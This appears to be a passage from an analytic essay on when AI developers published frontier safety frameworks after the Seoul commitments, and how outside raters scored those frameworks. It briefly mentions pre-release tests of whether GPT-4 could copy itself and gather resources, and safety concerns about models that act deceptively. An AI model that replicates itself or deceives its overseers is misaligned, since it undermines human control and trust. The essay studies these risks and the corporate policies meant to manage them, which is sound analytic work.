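| Technology Innovation Institute | 21 May 2024 | None by December 2025 | Non-publishing signatory |
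| Zhipu.ai | 21 May 2024 | None by December 2025 | Non-publishing signatory |
| MiniMax | By 7 February 2025 | None by December 2025 | Non-publishing signatory |
| 01.AI | By 7 February 2025 | None by December 2025 | Non-publishing signatory |

Magic's date comes from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which counts only four published frameworks in September 2024. Naver's is not among them, so either Naver published later or the paper missed its framework.

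### Nvidia, xAI and Magic

An outdated copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a web page that tracks the signatories' documents, lists Nvidia among the signatories that had yet to publish. That copy still labels OpenAI's framework a beta and xAI's a draft. A later copy lists Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* with the other eleven frameworks. METR had already counted it in the March 2025 edition of its comparison, so Nvidia probably published within weeks of the Paris summit. METR may also have been slow to notice the document. Either way, Nvidia belongs with the deadline adopters, although it signed too late to have the nine months' notice that the others had.

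xAI's date depends on whether a draft counts. The company called its February 2025 document a draft, and the file that METR links to has 20 February in its name, ten days after the Paris summit opened. xAI finalized the framework in August 2025, so by a strict standard it was six months late. However, OpenAI's first framework was also a beta, and it would be odd to date OpenAI's adoption from the version that replaced it. The table treats the two companies alike.

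OpenAI's draft was firmer than xAI's. OpenAI set rules in its beta about which models it could deploy, while xAI described thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to manage risk. xAI still did not commit to these measures in its final version, which METR quotes in its December 2025 edition, and said only that it "may utilize" them.

Magic published its policy before it signed the commitments. The copy of the commitments that AGORA collected in September 2024 lists only the original sixteen signatories, so Magic joined after its policy was already public. As far as the public record shows, it is the only company outside the first three to publish without having promised to. Naver, the other interim adopter, had signed in Seoul and published before the deadline. The two-stage model concerns organizations that are free to choose whether to adopt, so Magic's date is better evidence about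 Magic than Naver's date is about Naver.

### Signatories without a framework

In December 2025, METR counted the same twelve publishers as it had in March, and eight signatories still had no framework for severe risks. Any of the eight could publish one later, but it would be more than ten months past the deadline and would not keep the promise.

Two of them published something else instead. IBM summarized its existing AI governance practices, but according to METR this was not a framework for managing severe risks. IBM's response fits Meyer and Rowan's account, since it presents what the company already did as an answer to a new demand. Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a customer's own phone or appliance. This may suit Samsung's products better than a policy on biological weapons would have. By the hospital study's standard, Samsung customized,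 but it still did not write what it had promised.

Of the four companies that joined late, Magic already had a policy and Nvidia published one within weeks, but MiniMax and 01.AI published nothing in the following ten months. The British government had listed those two as signatories three days before the deadline. Of all the signatories, they look most like companies that wanted the credit for signing, because they made a promise that was about to fall due and then did not keep it. But we don't know what they told the British government, and they may have expected to have more time.

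The three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu.ai, did not publish frameworks. They may have cared more about approval at home, where a separate set of AI Safety Commitments mirrors the Seoul text, according to METR's summary of a Carnegie analysis. If so, the absence of frameworks is better evidence of which governments they wanted to satisfy than of how seriously they took severe risks.

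### Capability and early publication

Tolbert and Zucker used a city's characteristics as signs of its need for civil service reform. For AI developers, the closest equivalent is having a model near a dangerous capability. On that measure, need predicted early publication very well, since the first three developers to publish were also the leading ones at the time.

The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A generous count would make seven of the twenty signatories leading developers. If the order of publication were random, the chance that the first three publishers would all come from those seven is 7/20 × 6/19 × 5/18, or about 3 per cent. With five leading developers, it is under 1 per cent. The calculation assumes that we can identify the leaders without looking at who published first, which is harder than it sounds because people partly judge a company's standing by how it behaves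 on safety.

The companies themselves described a more modest need. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed its current model, Claude 2, at the second level, for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but pose no significant risk of catastrophe. It saw a real risk that the next generation would reach the third level, for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to replicate themselves. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, the post that launched Google DeepMind's policy, went further and described severe risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models".

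So the early adopters were preparing for a need they expected, which weakens the comparison with the cities. A company can expect dangerous models as soon as it plans to build larger ones. Anthropic also thought other companies' leading models were probably at the same level as Claude 2. If it was right, any developer with a comparable model in September 2023 had the same reason to publish, but only two more did so in the next eight months.

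The larger difficulty is that capability affects more than technical need. A leading developer also attracts more attention from governments and journalists, has more to lose from a scandal, and can afford a safety team to write the policy. Any of these could lead a company to publish a framework early even if it cared no more about safety than its rivals. Capability is therefore a confounder, because it influences both the date of publication and the conduct we might hope to predict from it. If the first three adopters go on to run more tests, the reason may be that they have more capable models to test.

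Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concludes that even the strongest performers lack adequate safeguards and that the rest of the industry is far behind on basic transparency and governance. We would expect that gap whether the strongest performers were more sincere or merely had larger staffs and more people watching them.

The technical need for a framework also grew between the first framework and the Paris deadline. METR reports that OpenAI rated its o1-preview and o1-mini models as a medium risk because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. OpenAI later judged that a version of its deep research system without safeguards was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create such threats. Anthropic had seen nothing so serious in the models of September 2023. A company a year or more behind the leaders could therefore have had as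 much need for a framework in February 2025 as OpenAI had when it published in December 2023. Its late publication might only reflect the time it took to build a comparable model.

We would need leading developers that waited and weak ones that adopted early to separate capability from sincerity. Magic is the best example of the second kind. It was a small developer of coding models, though it was openly trying to build artificial general intelligence by automating code and research. It promised in its policy to run detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying frontier coding models. Like Anthropic's, its need for a framework lay in the future, and was probably further off, so its early adoption counts slightly against the idea that capability alone explains the timing.

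Microsoft published its framework in February 2025, but it was already helping to review models for dangerous capabilities well over a year earlier. In an update for the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, OpenAI (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with Microsoft. The board had to approve any decision by either company to deploy a model above a certain level of capability, and GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed.

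### What twenty companies can show

In the 1983 study, the predictors of adoption did not predict it in the second stage. The equivalent test here is whether, among the seventeen signatories outside the first three, need distinguishes the nine that published from the eight that did not.

Capability seems a poor predictor of which firms in this group published. Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai both train general-purpose language models, and neither published. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, and Nvidia, mainly a hardware company, both did. Meta and xAI fit the need explanation better, as both were training large models to compete with the leaders. A researcher who followed Tolbert and Zucker would probably conclude that need had stopped predicting adoption and that the remaining publishers were seeking legitimacy.

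Seventeen companies are too few to show that a factor does not predict publication. Nationality, for example, looks like a strong predictor, since six of the eight American companies published (75 per cent), compared with three of the nine others (33 per cent). Yet if nationality made no difference, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small samples. To meet the usual 5 per cent standard, the split would have to be seven of eight against two of nine. A sample this small could therefore easily fail to reveal a factor that doubles a company's chance of publishing.

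The companies' twenty decisions were not independent either, so they provide less information than twenty separate decisions would. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, and the twelve companies that published frameworks could all read the earlier ones and talk to the same non-profit about them.

The dates support the narrower conclusion that companies outside the small leading group could publish early, as Magic did. Differences of a few days within February 2025 are too small to be evidence of motive.

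### The rush before Paris

Of the original signatories that still had to publish a framework, only Naver did so before the weeks around the deadline. Six others published close to the deadline, as did Nvidia, which had joined late.

A sceptic would say that these companies published for show. They had almost nine months to write a policy they had called important, and most produced it only when others were about to check. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported on 19 February that most of the sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise as written. In the same announcement, Jimmy Pham called on governments and civil society to stop companies from profiting from the "reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through. The easiest way to get those benefits is to publish, by the deadline, a document that commits the company to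 as little as possible.

The view that companies published for show has some force, but the rush before the summit is poor evidence for it. People finish work at deadlines whatever their reasons, and the commitments didn't reward companies for finishing early. Even Google DeepMind, one of the first three adopters, timed its work to the summit. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that the company published an updated framework on 4 February, the week before the Paris meeting. If publishing close to a summit were a sign of publishing for show, it would count against Google DeepMind too.

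On the more favourable reading, companies that published frameworks in February 2025 kept a promise they could easily have broken. Six original signatories missed the deadline without any formal consequence. Publishing also gave critics a written statement they could later quote against the company, which its lawyers would presumably have preferred to avoid.

Some companies could probably go without a framework more easily than others. Journalists and governments would have noticed if large companies like Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had published nothing. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi, faced much less attention. In the American climate programme, the prominent utilities under the most political pressure likewise joined early and did the most. A company that publishes because people are watching may be seeking approval, but the same pressure could also encourage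 it to follow its framework.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half the signatories were serious about their promises and half wanted only the credit. Nine in ten of the serious companies publish by the deadline, and so do six in ten of the others, because they would lose some of the credit by staying silent. Of the companies that publish, 60 per cent are then serious, compared with 20 per cent of those that don't. With numbers like these, silence should lower our opinion of a company much more than publication should raise it.

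The real proportions are unknown, and publishing would be stronger evidence of sincerity if few credit-seeking companies did it. Whatever the proportions, whether a company published is more useful evidence than when it did, because serious and credit-seeking companies would both tend to publish close to the date they had agreed to.

### The reasons the first three gave

All of the first three gave technical reasons for their frameworks, but the reasons differed in how closely they concerned the company's own models.

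Anthropic's policy was the most specific. Anthropic rated Claude 2 and said it expected the security and deployment requirements for the third level to be difficult constraints that might take effect within a year or two. It promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to comply. When it announced the policy, Anthropic compared it to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before they sell a product. It also assured customers that nothing would change for current users of Claude, so the burden of the promise lay mostly in the future.

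OpenAI presented its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) as an answer to a gap in knowledge, arguing that the scientific study of catastrophic risks from AI had fallen far short of what was needed. "We really need to have science," Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, told Axios (*OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023).

OpenAI had already done some of that science. In its update for the Bletchley summit, it reported that outside experts had tested before release whether GPT-4 could help with weapons and cyberattacks or replicate itself. In some cases, testers researching weapons-related questions finished several hours sooner with GPT-4 than with ordinary search tools, without losing accuracy. The model explained some software vulnerabilities but was poor at building attacks that used them. Testers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit,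 found early versions ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources.

These results give OpenAI a credible technical reason to be concerned. OpenAI had run these tests without a framework, so the framework added only a public statement of what the company would do about the results. OpenAI would have needed that statement either to bind itself or to reassure outsiders.

Google DeepMind's reasons were the least tied to its current models. The company wanted to be ready for capabilities it did not yet expect, and it aimed to have the policy working by early 2025, which it thought would be well before the risks appeared. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* drew on a wider discussion of such policies and cited the British government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. This resembles a later adopter taking up an approach that others had already made respectable. But the framework also rested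 on original technical work, since the company had built its own tests for dangerous capabilities and tried them on its most advanced models.

Three cases are too few to establish a trend from adopting out of need towards adopting for legitimacy. They do show that, even among early adopters, frameworks could have quite different relations to the models they covered.

### Outside pressure on the first three

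The first three firms' policies were connected. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, ARC Evals, now called METR, helped Anthropic write its policy and published an outline of the general idea a few days after Anthropic's release. OpenAI's framework had a similar structure under a different name. Google DeepMind thanked METR for its expertise. In Tolbert and Zucker's account, the champion arrives after the earliest adopters, but here METR was involved from the start.

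Governments were involved early too. Anthropic wrote in the first safety framework that its commitments were in the spirit of ARC Evals' work and of policy proposals then emerging in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Some of the framework's requirements for then-current models overlapped significantly with voluntary commitments that Anthropic and other companies had already made to the White House in July 2023.

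Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies. Anthropic replied with *Responsible Capability Scaling*, in which it welcomed the government's support for such policies and said it would like every frontier developer to adopt one. The next sentence begins, "This motivated the publication" of its policy. "This" might refer to the government's support, to the wish that others would follow, or to Anthropic's belief that such policies were necessary. On the first two readings, Anthropic was acting partly with an outside audience in mind. But it was writing to the summit's host and explaining a decision it had already made. Such accounts can drift from the original reasons, as personnel managers' later explanations of their offices did in Dobbin and Sutton's study.

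Companies could answer Britain's request without publishing a framework, so the request does not explain why some published one. OpenAI's reply of 26 October 2023 described a framework it was still writing. Alaga and colleagues mention a review that compared the companies' statements before the Bletchley summit with 42 practices the government had proposed, but almost a year later they counted only four published frameworks. The summit may have hurried OpenAI into announcing its framework, which it published almost eight weeks after the announcement.

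OpenAI may have had another reason to reassure people. The newspaper Dawn noted that the framework appeared one month after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was reinstated a few days later. US media had reported that board members thought he favoured fast development over questions of risk. The crisis cannot explain the decision to write the framework, because OpenAI had announced it in October, before the dismissal. But it could have affected the publication date or how the company presented the policy.

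Google DeepMind published four days before the Seoul summit. In *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic guessed that the company might have rushed the document to have something ready. The critic had heard that its safety team had better and more detailed plans. But the company had already worked on evaluations, so the subject was not new to it. Still, the timing is unlikely to be chance. Google already had a framework when it signed the commitments, so it did not have to explain being without one.

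The wish to shape regulation is harder to document, but each company was clearly addressing people who might make rules. Anthropic hoped that its policy would inspire policymakers and other companies, and that widespread adoption would lead to a "race to the top" in which companies competed to solve safety problems. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, presented OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk to a Senate forum on AI twelve days before the company published its framework. Google DeepMind hoped that sharing its approach would help others agree on standards.

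Lawmakers eventually adopted something similar. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and these thresholds may be tiered. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. A developer that already organized its policy this way would find such rules easier to meet.

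That gives early adopters a commercial reason to publish, though not necessarily an insincere one. Someone who sincerely feared AI-assisted weapons would also want other companies to follow the same rules, to reduce the danger and to avoid losing customers to a less careful competitor. Anthropic's stated hopes could come from commercial interest or from sincere concern. They are hard to reconcile with the simple version of the two-stage model, in which early adopters respond to their own internal needs and only late ones consider how outsiders will react.

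### The reasons the deadline adopters gave

Six of the seven deadline adopters had already given the same reason for publishing when they signed the commitments in Seoul nine months earlier. Signatories promised to develop their frontier models responsibly "in furtherance of safe and trustworthy AI" and to publish a framework to show others how they had done so. Each company might also have had its own reasons, but the promise was reason enough to publish, and a company that cited it in February 2025 told readers nothing new.

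Comparing the two groups' reasons directly is unfair, because in 2023 Anthropic had to explain why it was publishing a kind of policy that no other developer had. By 2025 the deadline adopters could rely on the commitments for that argument and describe their procedures. We would therefore expect a company adopting then to give less explanation for its policy, even if it worried as much as Anthropic did.

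A somewhat better comparison is how far the companies connected their frameworks to their own models. In the passages on capability thresholds that METR quotes, Meta asks whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, Amazon promises safeguards once one of its frontier models crosses a threshold, and G42 gives an initial list of capabilities to monitor. Anthropic disclosed how close Claude 2 was to its thresholds, but in these passages the three companies don't do the same for their current models. They may not have tested them, or the models may have been too weak for the answer to matter.

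Some deadline adopters tailored the idea to their own business. Cohere focused on risks to the companies that use its models, including malware, insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. G42 discussed AI tools for designing biological molecules, which few researchers had studied as a source of risk, and argued that it needed to develop new measures for them. Nvidia made its risk categories depend on a model's capabilities, its intended use and how independently it operates. The two-stage model predicts that late adopters will copy the standard version, but these three companies departed from that version in ways that reflect what they make or sell.

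## What the frameworks commit firms to: scored comparisons

Companies that give the same reason for publishing a safety framework can promise very different things. The promises are easier to compare than the reasons, because all twelve frameworks are public and cover roughly the same subjects. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025, revised 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored all twelve against a single set of criteria.

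### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues adapted their benchmark from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed severe risks for decades. Under this approach, a company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then picks measurable signs that a risk is growing and sets, in advance, the controls it must have in place when each sign appears. If it can't meet that requirement, it pauses development or deployment until it can. Stelling and colleagues turned this approach into 65 weighted criteria and applied them to each framework, which produced 780 scores.

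The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks, including ones not yet listed. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and the thresholds that follow from that. Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse and the monitoring of both. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who checks them and what the public learns about them.

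Each criterion is scored from 0 to 100 per cent. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0, a bare acknowledgement gets 10, a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps gets 50, and only an exemplary one gets 100. One criterion is whether the company defines, at least in words, the risk it will accept in each domain. Meta scored 75 per cent because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it is trying to prevent. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than wording that leaves the company a choice, such as "we may consider".

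The four dimension scores average to the overall score. Anthropic's 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent, for instance, give 34 per cent.

| Company | Group | Overall score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | First three | 34 |
| OpenAI | First three | 33 |
| G42 | Deadline adopter | 24 |
| Meta | Deadline adopter | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | First three | 20 |
| Microsoft | Deadline adopter | 18 |
| Amazon | Deadline adopter | 18 |
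| xAI | Deadline adopter | 16 |
| Nvidia | Deadline adopter | 16 |
| Magic | Interim adopter | 11 |
| Naver | Interim adopter | 10 |
| Cohere | Deadline adopter | 8 |

All of these scores are low, and Stelling and colleagues say they deliberately set an aspirational standard. A company that copied the best provision found in any framework on every criterion would score only 54 per cent. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing companies than for judging whether any of them is adequate.

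### Where "early" ends

The first three average 29 per cent, the interim adopters 10.5 and the deadline adopters 17.3. Averages assume that a step from 10 to 20 means as much as a step from 20 to 30, which is doubtful for a scale like this one. A safer comparison uses only the order of the scores. If we pair each of the first three with each of the other nine companies, the earlier publisher scores higher in 25 of 27 pairings. In the other two, Google DeepMind scores lower than G42 and Meta.

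If publication order had nothing to do with the scores, the first three companies would be a random draw from the twelve. Only 4 of the 220 possible trios would win 25 or more pairings, so the probability of a result this strong would be about 1.8 per cent.

This apparent support for the two-stage model depends on where we draw the line between early and late adopters. The table repeats the calculation for three possible lines.

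| Who counts as early | Early average (%) | Later average (%) | Pairings won by the early group | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | 29.0 | 15.8 | 25 of 27 | About 2% |
| First three and Magic | 24.5 | 16.4 | 24 of 32 | About 10% |
| First three, Magic and Naver | 21.6 | 17.3 | 21 of 35 | About 30% |

With the line at the Paris deadline, the early group wins 60 per cent of its pairings, compared with about half expected by chance. The result changes so much because Magic and Naver published before the deadline adopters but score lower than all of them except Cohere. They lower the later group's average when the first line is used and the early group's when the third is used.

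There is a case for each line between early and late adopters. The Seoul summit separates companies that published before any general promise existed from those that published after it. However, Magic published voluntarily, as the first three companies did, which is a reason to group it with them. The deadline is the most natural line for a reader who wants to know whether a company waited until the last moment. A researcher who chose among these lines after seeing the scores could get almost any answer.

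The interim adopters score lower than both the earlier and the later group, so promises do not get steadily weaker with later publication. The scores look more like two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, followed by ten other companies spread between 8 and 24 per cent. Google DeepMind published nine months before the deadline adopters, but its score is in the middle of theirs.

Capability explains the order of the scores about as well as timing does. Stelling and colleagues name five companies as having the most capable models at the time of writing: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. These five average 24.8 per cent, and the other seven average 15 per cent. When each of the five is paired with each of the seven, the five score higher in 29.5 of 35 pairings, counting a tie as half. A result that good would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Within the five, the three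 earliest adopters score higher than Meta and xAI in five of six pairings, so timing may explain some of the difference that capability does not. With only five companies, though, a result that good would occur by chance one time in five.

### What the first three promise that others do not

The first three lead in every dimension, but by different amounts.

| Dimension | First three (%) | Interim adopters (%) | Deadline adopters (%) |
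|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26.7 | 9.5 | 14.4 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 23.3 | 10.5 | 15.9 |
| Risk treatment | 35.3 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Risk governance | 32.0 | 14.0 | 20.7 |

Their largest lead is in risk treatment, where the promises are mostly about tests and safeguards. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for explaining how it will draw out a model's full abilities during testing. A test that fails to do this can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic was the only company to score 100 per cent on how often it will test, because it set both a time limit and a limit based on growth in computing power. It also scored highest on sharing results, with summaries for the public and fuller reports for its board. Companies learn to write promises like these by running tests, so the promises fit the idea that the leading developers wrote from experience.

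The early adopters' lead in governance comes entirely from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has a named officer who approves training and deployment decisions, and staff can report breaches to that officer anonymously. OpenAI has an internal group that reviews test results and recommends what to do, and a board committee can reverse management's decision. Google DeepMind scored 12 per cent, below every deadline adopter except Cohere, partly because it refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them.

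Late adopters lead on some of the criteria that demand original analysis. Meta and xAI scored highest for describing how a model could contribute to a disaster. Meta sets out scenarios such as an AI system breaking into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help, and lists the abilities the system would need. xAI breaks the making of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. Amazon, which runs a very large cloud business, gives almost three pages to security and names the encryption standards it uses. These passages are unlikely to have been borrowed from the first three frameworks.

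All twelve frameworks share some gaps. Every company scored 0 on promising that outside testers could publish their findings without interference. No company states how likely a severe harm must be for it to consider the risk unacceptable. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it gives no probability.

### The versions that SaferAI scored

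Stelling and colleagues scored the versions in force during their assessment. By then, the first three adopters had all revised their original frameworks. Anthropic's scored text dates from May 2025, three months after most of the deadline adopters published their first frameworks. OpenAI had replaced its beta, and Google DeepMind was on version 3.0. The scores therefore compare early adopters with late ones, and the early adopters had at least nine more months to revise.

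If extra time helped, as it normally would, some of the first three firms' lead comes from practice and is weak evidence of why they adopted. But revision can also lower a score. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and xAI had both weakened some of their wording between versions. Google DeepMind and Meta are only one point apart, so an earlier Google DeepMind text might well have scored above Meta's.

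A fairer test would score every company's first framework on the same 65 criteria. SaferAI's 2024 ratings can't replace this test because they also counted research papers and the reports that companies release with their models. This favoured companies that publish a lot.

The scores also measure whether a promise is present, not how good it is. A company that sets a threshold so high that no model could reach it before causing harm would get the same credit as one that sets a sensible threshold. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a company with careful internal practices but a short public document will score badly. They took each framework at face value, and choosing between a 25 and a 50, for example, is a matter of judgement. Two other researchers reviewed the first set of scores for consistency.

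Other raters disagree about the middle of the table. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent overall and Meta 5 per cent. The Future of Life Institute gave each of the first three companies a C+ for their frameworks, and gave Meta and xAI a D+. Both raters put Google DeepMind clearly ahead of Meta, but the AI Lab Watch score covers much more than the framework, so it doesn't correct the framework scores.

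### When ambitious text is cheap

G42, an Emirati AI company whose models are less capable than the leaders', came third. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the paper discloses. Even if the scoring was fair, people who knew SaferAI's view of good risk management helped draft a text that SaferAI then judged by that view. Siméon Campos, one of the paper's authors, was also lead author of the work that the criteria come from.

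G42 is a deadline adopter, so its high score narrows the first three adopters' lead. Without G42, the first three score higher in 23 of 24 pairings, and the deadline adopters' average falls from 17.3 to 16.2 per cent.

Stelling and colleagues found that on 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five with the leading models scored highest. They suggest two explanations. The leaders could learn from these companies, or companies far from the frontier may face less pressure to carry out their promises, which makes an ambitious document easier to publish.

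An invented example illustrates the second explanation. Suppose two companies each promise to spend $100 million on security once a model crosses a certain threshold. One sees an 80 per cent chance of crossing it within two years, so its expected cost over that period is $80 million. The other sees a 5 per cent chance, so its expected cost is $5 million. Their frameworks contain the same promise and would get the same score, but the first company's expected cost is sixteen times the second's.

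The argument applies only to promises that depend on a threshold, such as G42's security requirements, which scored 90 per cent. G42 also scored 90 per cent for promising yearly outside audits and for promising a standing committee of senior staff to oversee AI risk, neither of which depends on G42 developing a stronger model. Naver similarly promised to test its models every three months, or sooner if their performance grew sixfold.

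If ambitious commitments generally demanded little of weaker developers, we would expect most of them to write ambitious frameworks. But apart from G42, the companies outside the leading five average only 13.5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may also face less pressure to document their risk management. Low pressure could explain a bold framework, because nobody will make the company act on it, or a thin one, because nobody will complain. It therefore tells us little about any particular company's motive, and we should compare ambition mainly among companies at a similar distance from their thresholds.

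### Do the late frameworks follow the common pattern?

METR's comparison provides a simple way to check the prediction that late frameworks will be more alike. METR lists nine common elements, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development, and records which of the twelve frameworks contain each one. Counting the elements in each framework gives every company a score out of nine.

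The frameworks of the first three adopters contain all nine elements, as do those of Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon's has eight, Magic's seven, xAI's six, Naver's and Nvidia's five each, and Cohere's four. The first three adopters average nine elements, the interim adopters six and the deadline adopters 7.1.

On this count, the late frameworks contain fewer of the listed elements than the early ones, but this is partly because of how the list was made. METR drew up its first version in August 2024 from only three policies, evidently those of the first three companies to adopt one, so we should expect those three to contain every element. The useful comparison is among the companies that wrote theirs afterwards. Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon include almost all the elements, while xAI, Nvidia and Cohere leave out a third or more. All seven published at about the same time, so timing can't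 explain the difference.

The Seoul commitments provide a standard that METR did not choose. Six of METR's elements correspond to promises in them: the timing of evaluations, capability thresholds, weight security, deployment safeguards, and the two kinds of halting condition. The same six companies cover all six elements. The interim adopters average 4 of the 6, and the deadline adopters average 4.6.

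So companies that had the Seoul outline did not, as a group, follow it more closely than companies that had started without it. One reason may be that the outline resembles the early frameworks. The first three already linked thresholds to safeguards when the governments and companies agreed on the text. Following Seoul was therefore nearly the same as following the early adopters, and Meta, G42 and Microsoft did both.

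METR's list may also be unfair to the companies that score lowest on it. Under the Seoul commitments, signatories could base thresholds on estimated risk as well as on a model's capabilities, but METR counts only capability thresholds. Nvidia calculates risk from the likelihood of a harm, its severity and how easily people could observe it. Cohere rates likelihood and severity from low to very high. On a generous reading, both systems might satisfy the Seoul wording, but neither has the tripwires that make other frameworks checkable.

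Companies can also cover the same topic in quite different ways. METR finds accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks, yet Stelling and colleagues' scores on governance, which overlaps heavily with accountability, range from 7 to 49 per cent. Similar wording is better evidence of imitation than a shared topic. Anthropic says it will seek outside input while "developing and conducting capability and safeguards assessments", and G42 promises to "solicit external expert advice for capability and safeguards assessments". Both also let staff report non-compliance anonymously. G42 or its advisers probably consulted Anthropic's policy. METR has also published example frameworks that firms can use as templates, including one for companies not yet at the frontier.

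The network prediction from the hospital study fits the evidence slightly better. The frameworks of Microsoft and Amazon, which have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, contain nine and eight of METR's elements, against an average of 6.6 for the other five deadline adopters. Amazon's framework covers the same three threats as Anthropic's: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Microsoft grades capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI has used several of the same labels. But Meta and G42 have no such partner among the first three adopters and match the pattern just as fully.

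The four deadline adopters closest to METR's pattern average about 20 per cent on SaferAI's criteria, compared with about 13 per cent for the three furthest from it, so following the pattern does not go with weaker promises in this group. The gap is partly due to overlap, since SaferAI also rewards thresholds, halting conditions and thorough testing. Still, marking companies down for writing a standard framework would penalize the higher-scoring late adopters.

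### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project released its Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025, much closer to the deadline. The tracker assessed whether each of the sixteen original signatories had publicly fulfilled every part of its commitment. It also gave each company a letter grade for the quality of its policy as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out.

Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, failed to fulfil at least one component. The announcement described the risk thresholds of all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, as vague and incomplete. But it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing the dangers that safety experts had warned about, including biological weapons and models that act deceptively.

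*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technologies, gives the tracker's totals as six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short. Those that fell short are probably the six original signatories that never published a framework. If so, Meta and xAI were two of the four partial cases, and the other two came from the remaining eight publishers. Between two and four of the six deadline adopters that signed in Seoul would then have had a complete framework. Companies could evidently publish at the last moment and still cover everything they had promised to cover.

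One small advocacy group made the tracker, and the grades depend on how that group read an outline that leaves a lot to the companies. The grade for xAI may also have held only briefly, because the draft that METR links to is dated the day after the announcement. But the tracker's grades, unlike SaferAI's scores, date from when the deadline adopters' texts were new. Anthropic came first in both. The results differ for Meta, which missed a component in the tracker but came fourth in SaferAI's ranking, largely because SaferAI gave its threat scenarios a lot of credit.

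A framework can contain every component and still leave the company free to decide later. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised protection against theft of its most dangerous models "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Google DeepMind wrote in the same month that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic, in the version that SaferAI scored, allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Stelling and colleagues point out that such clauses tie each company's standard to the others', so when one company weakens its standard, the standard for the rest falls too. The clauses appear in both early and late frameworks.

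## Whether firms did what they had promised

Escape clauses matter less if a company keeps the promises around them. Outsiders can check mainly the promises about tests and reports, because most companies have never reported reaching a threshold. The widest comparison of early and late signatories covers an older set of promises, which AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024.

### Early and late signatories at the White House

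Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that signed the eight commitments, which included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on capabilities and safety. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point for each indicator that its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

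OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent. The companies signed in three rounds, and each round scored lower than the one before.

| Signed | Companies | Average score (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0 | 36.7 to 83.3 |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6 | 36.7 to 53.3 |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3 | |

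Wang and colleagues give two different scores each for Palantir and Scale AI. The table uses the higher scores, which come from their list of individual indicators. Using the lower ones would reduce the September average slightly, to 42.9 per cent.

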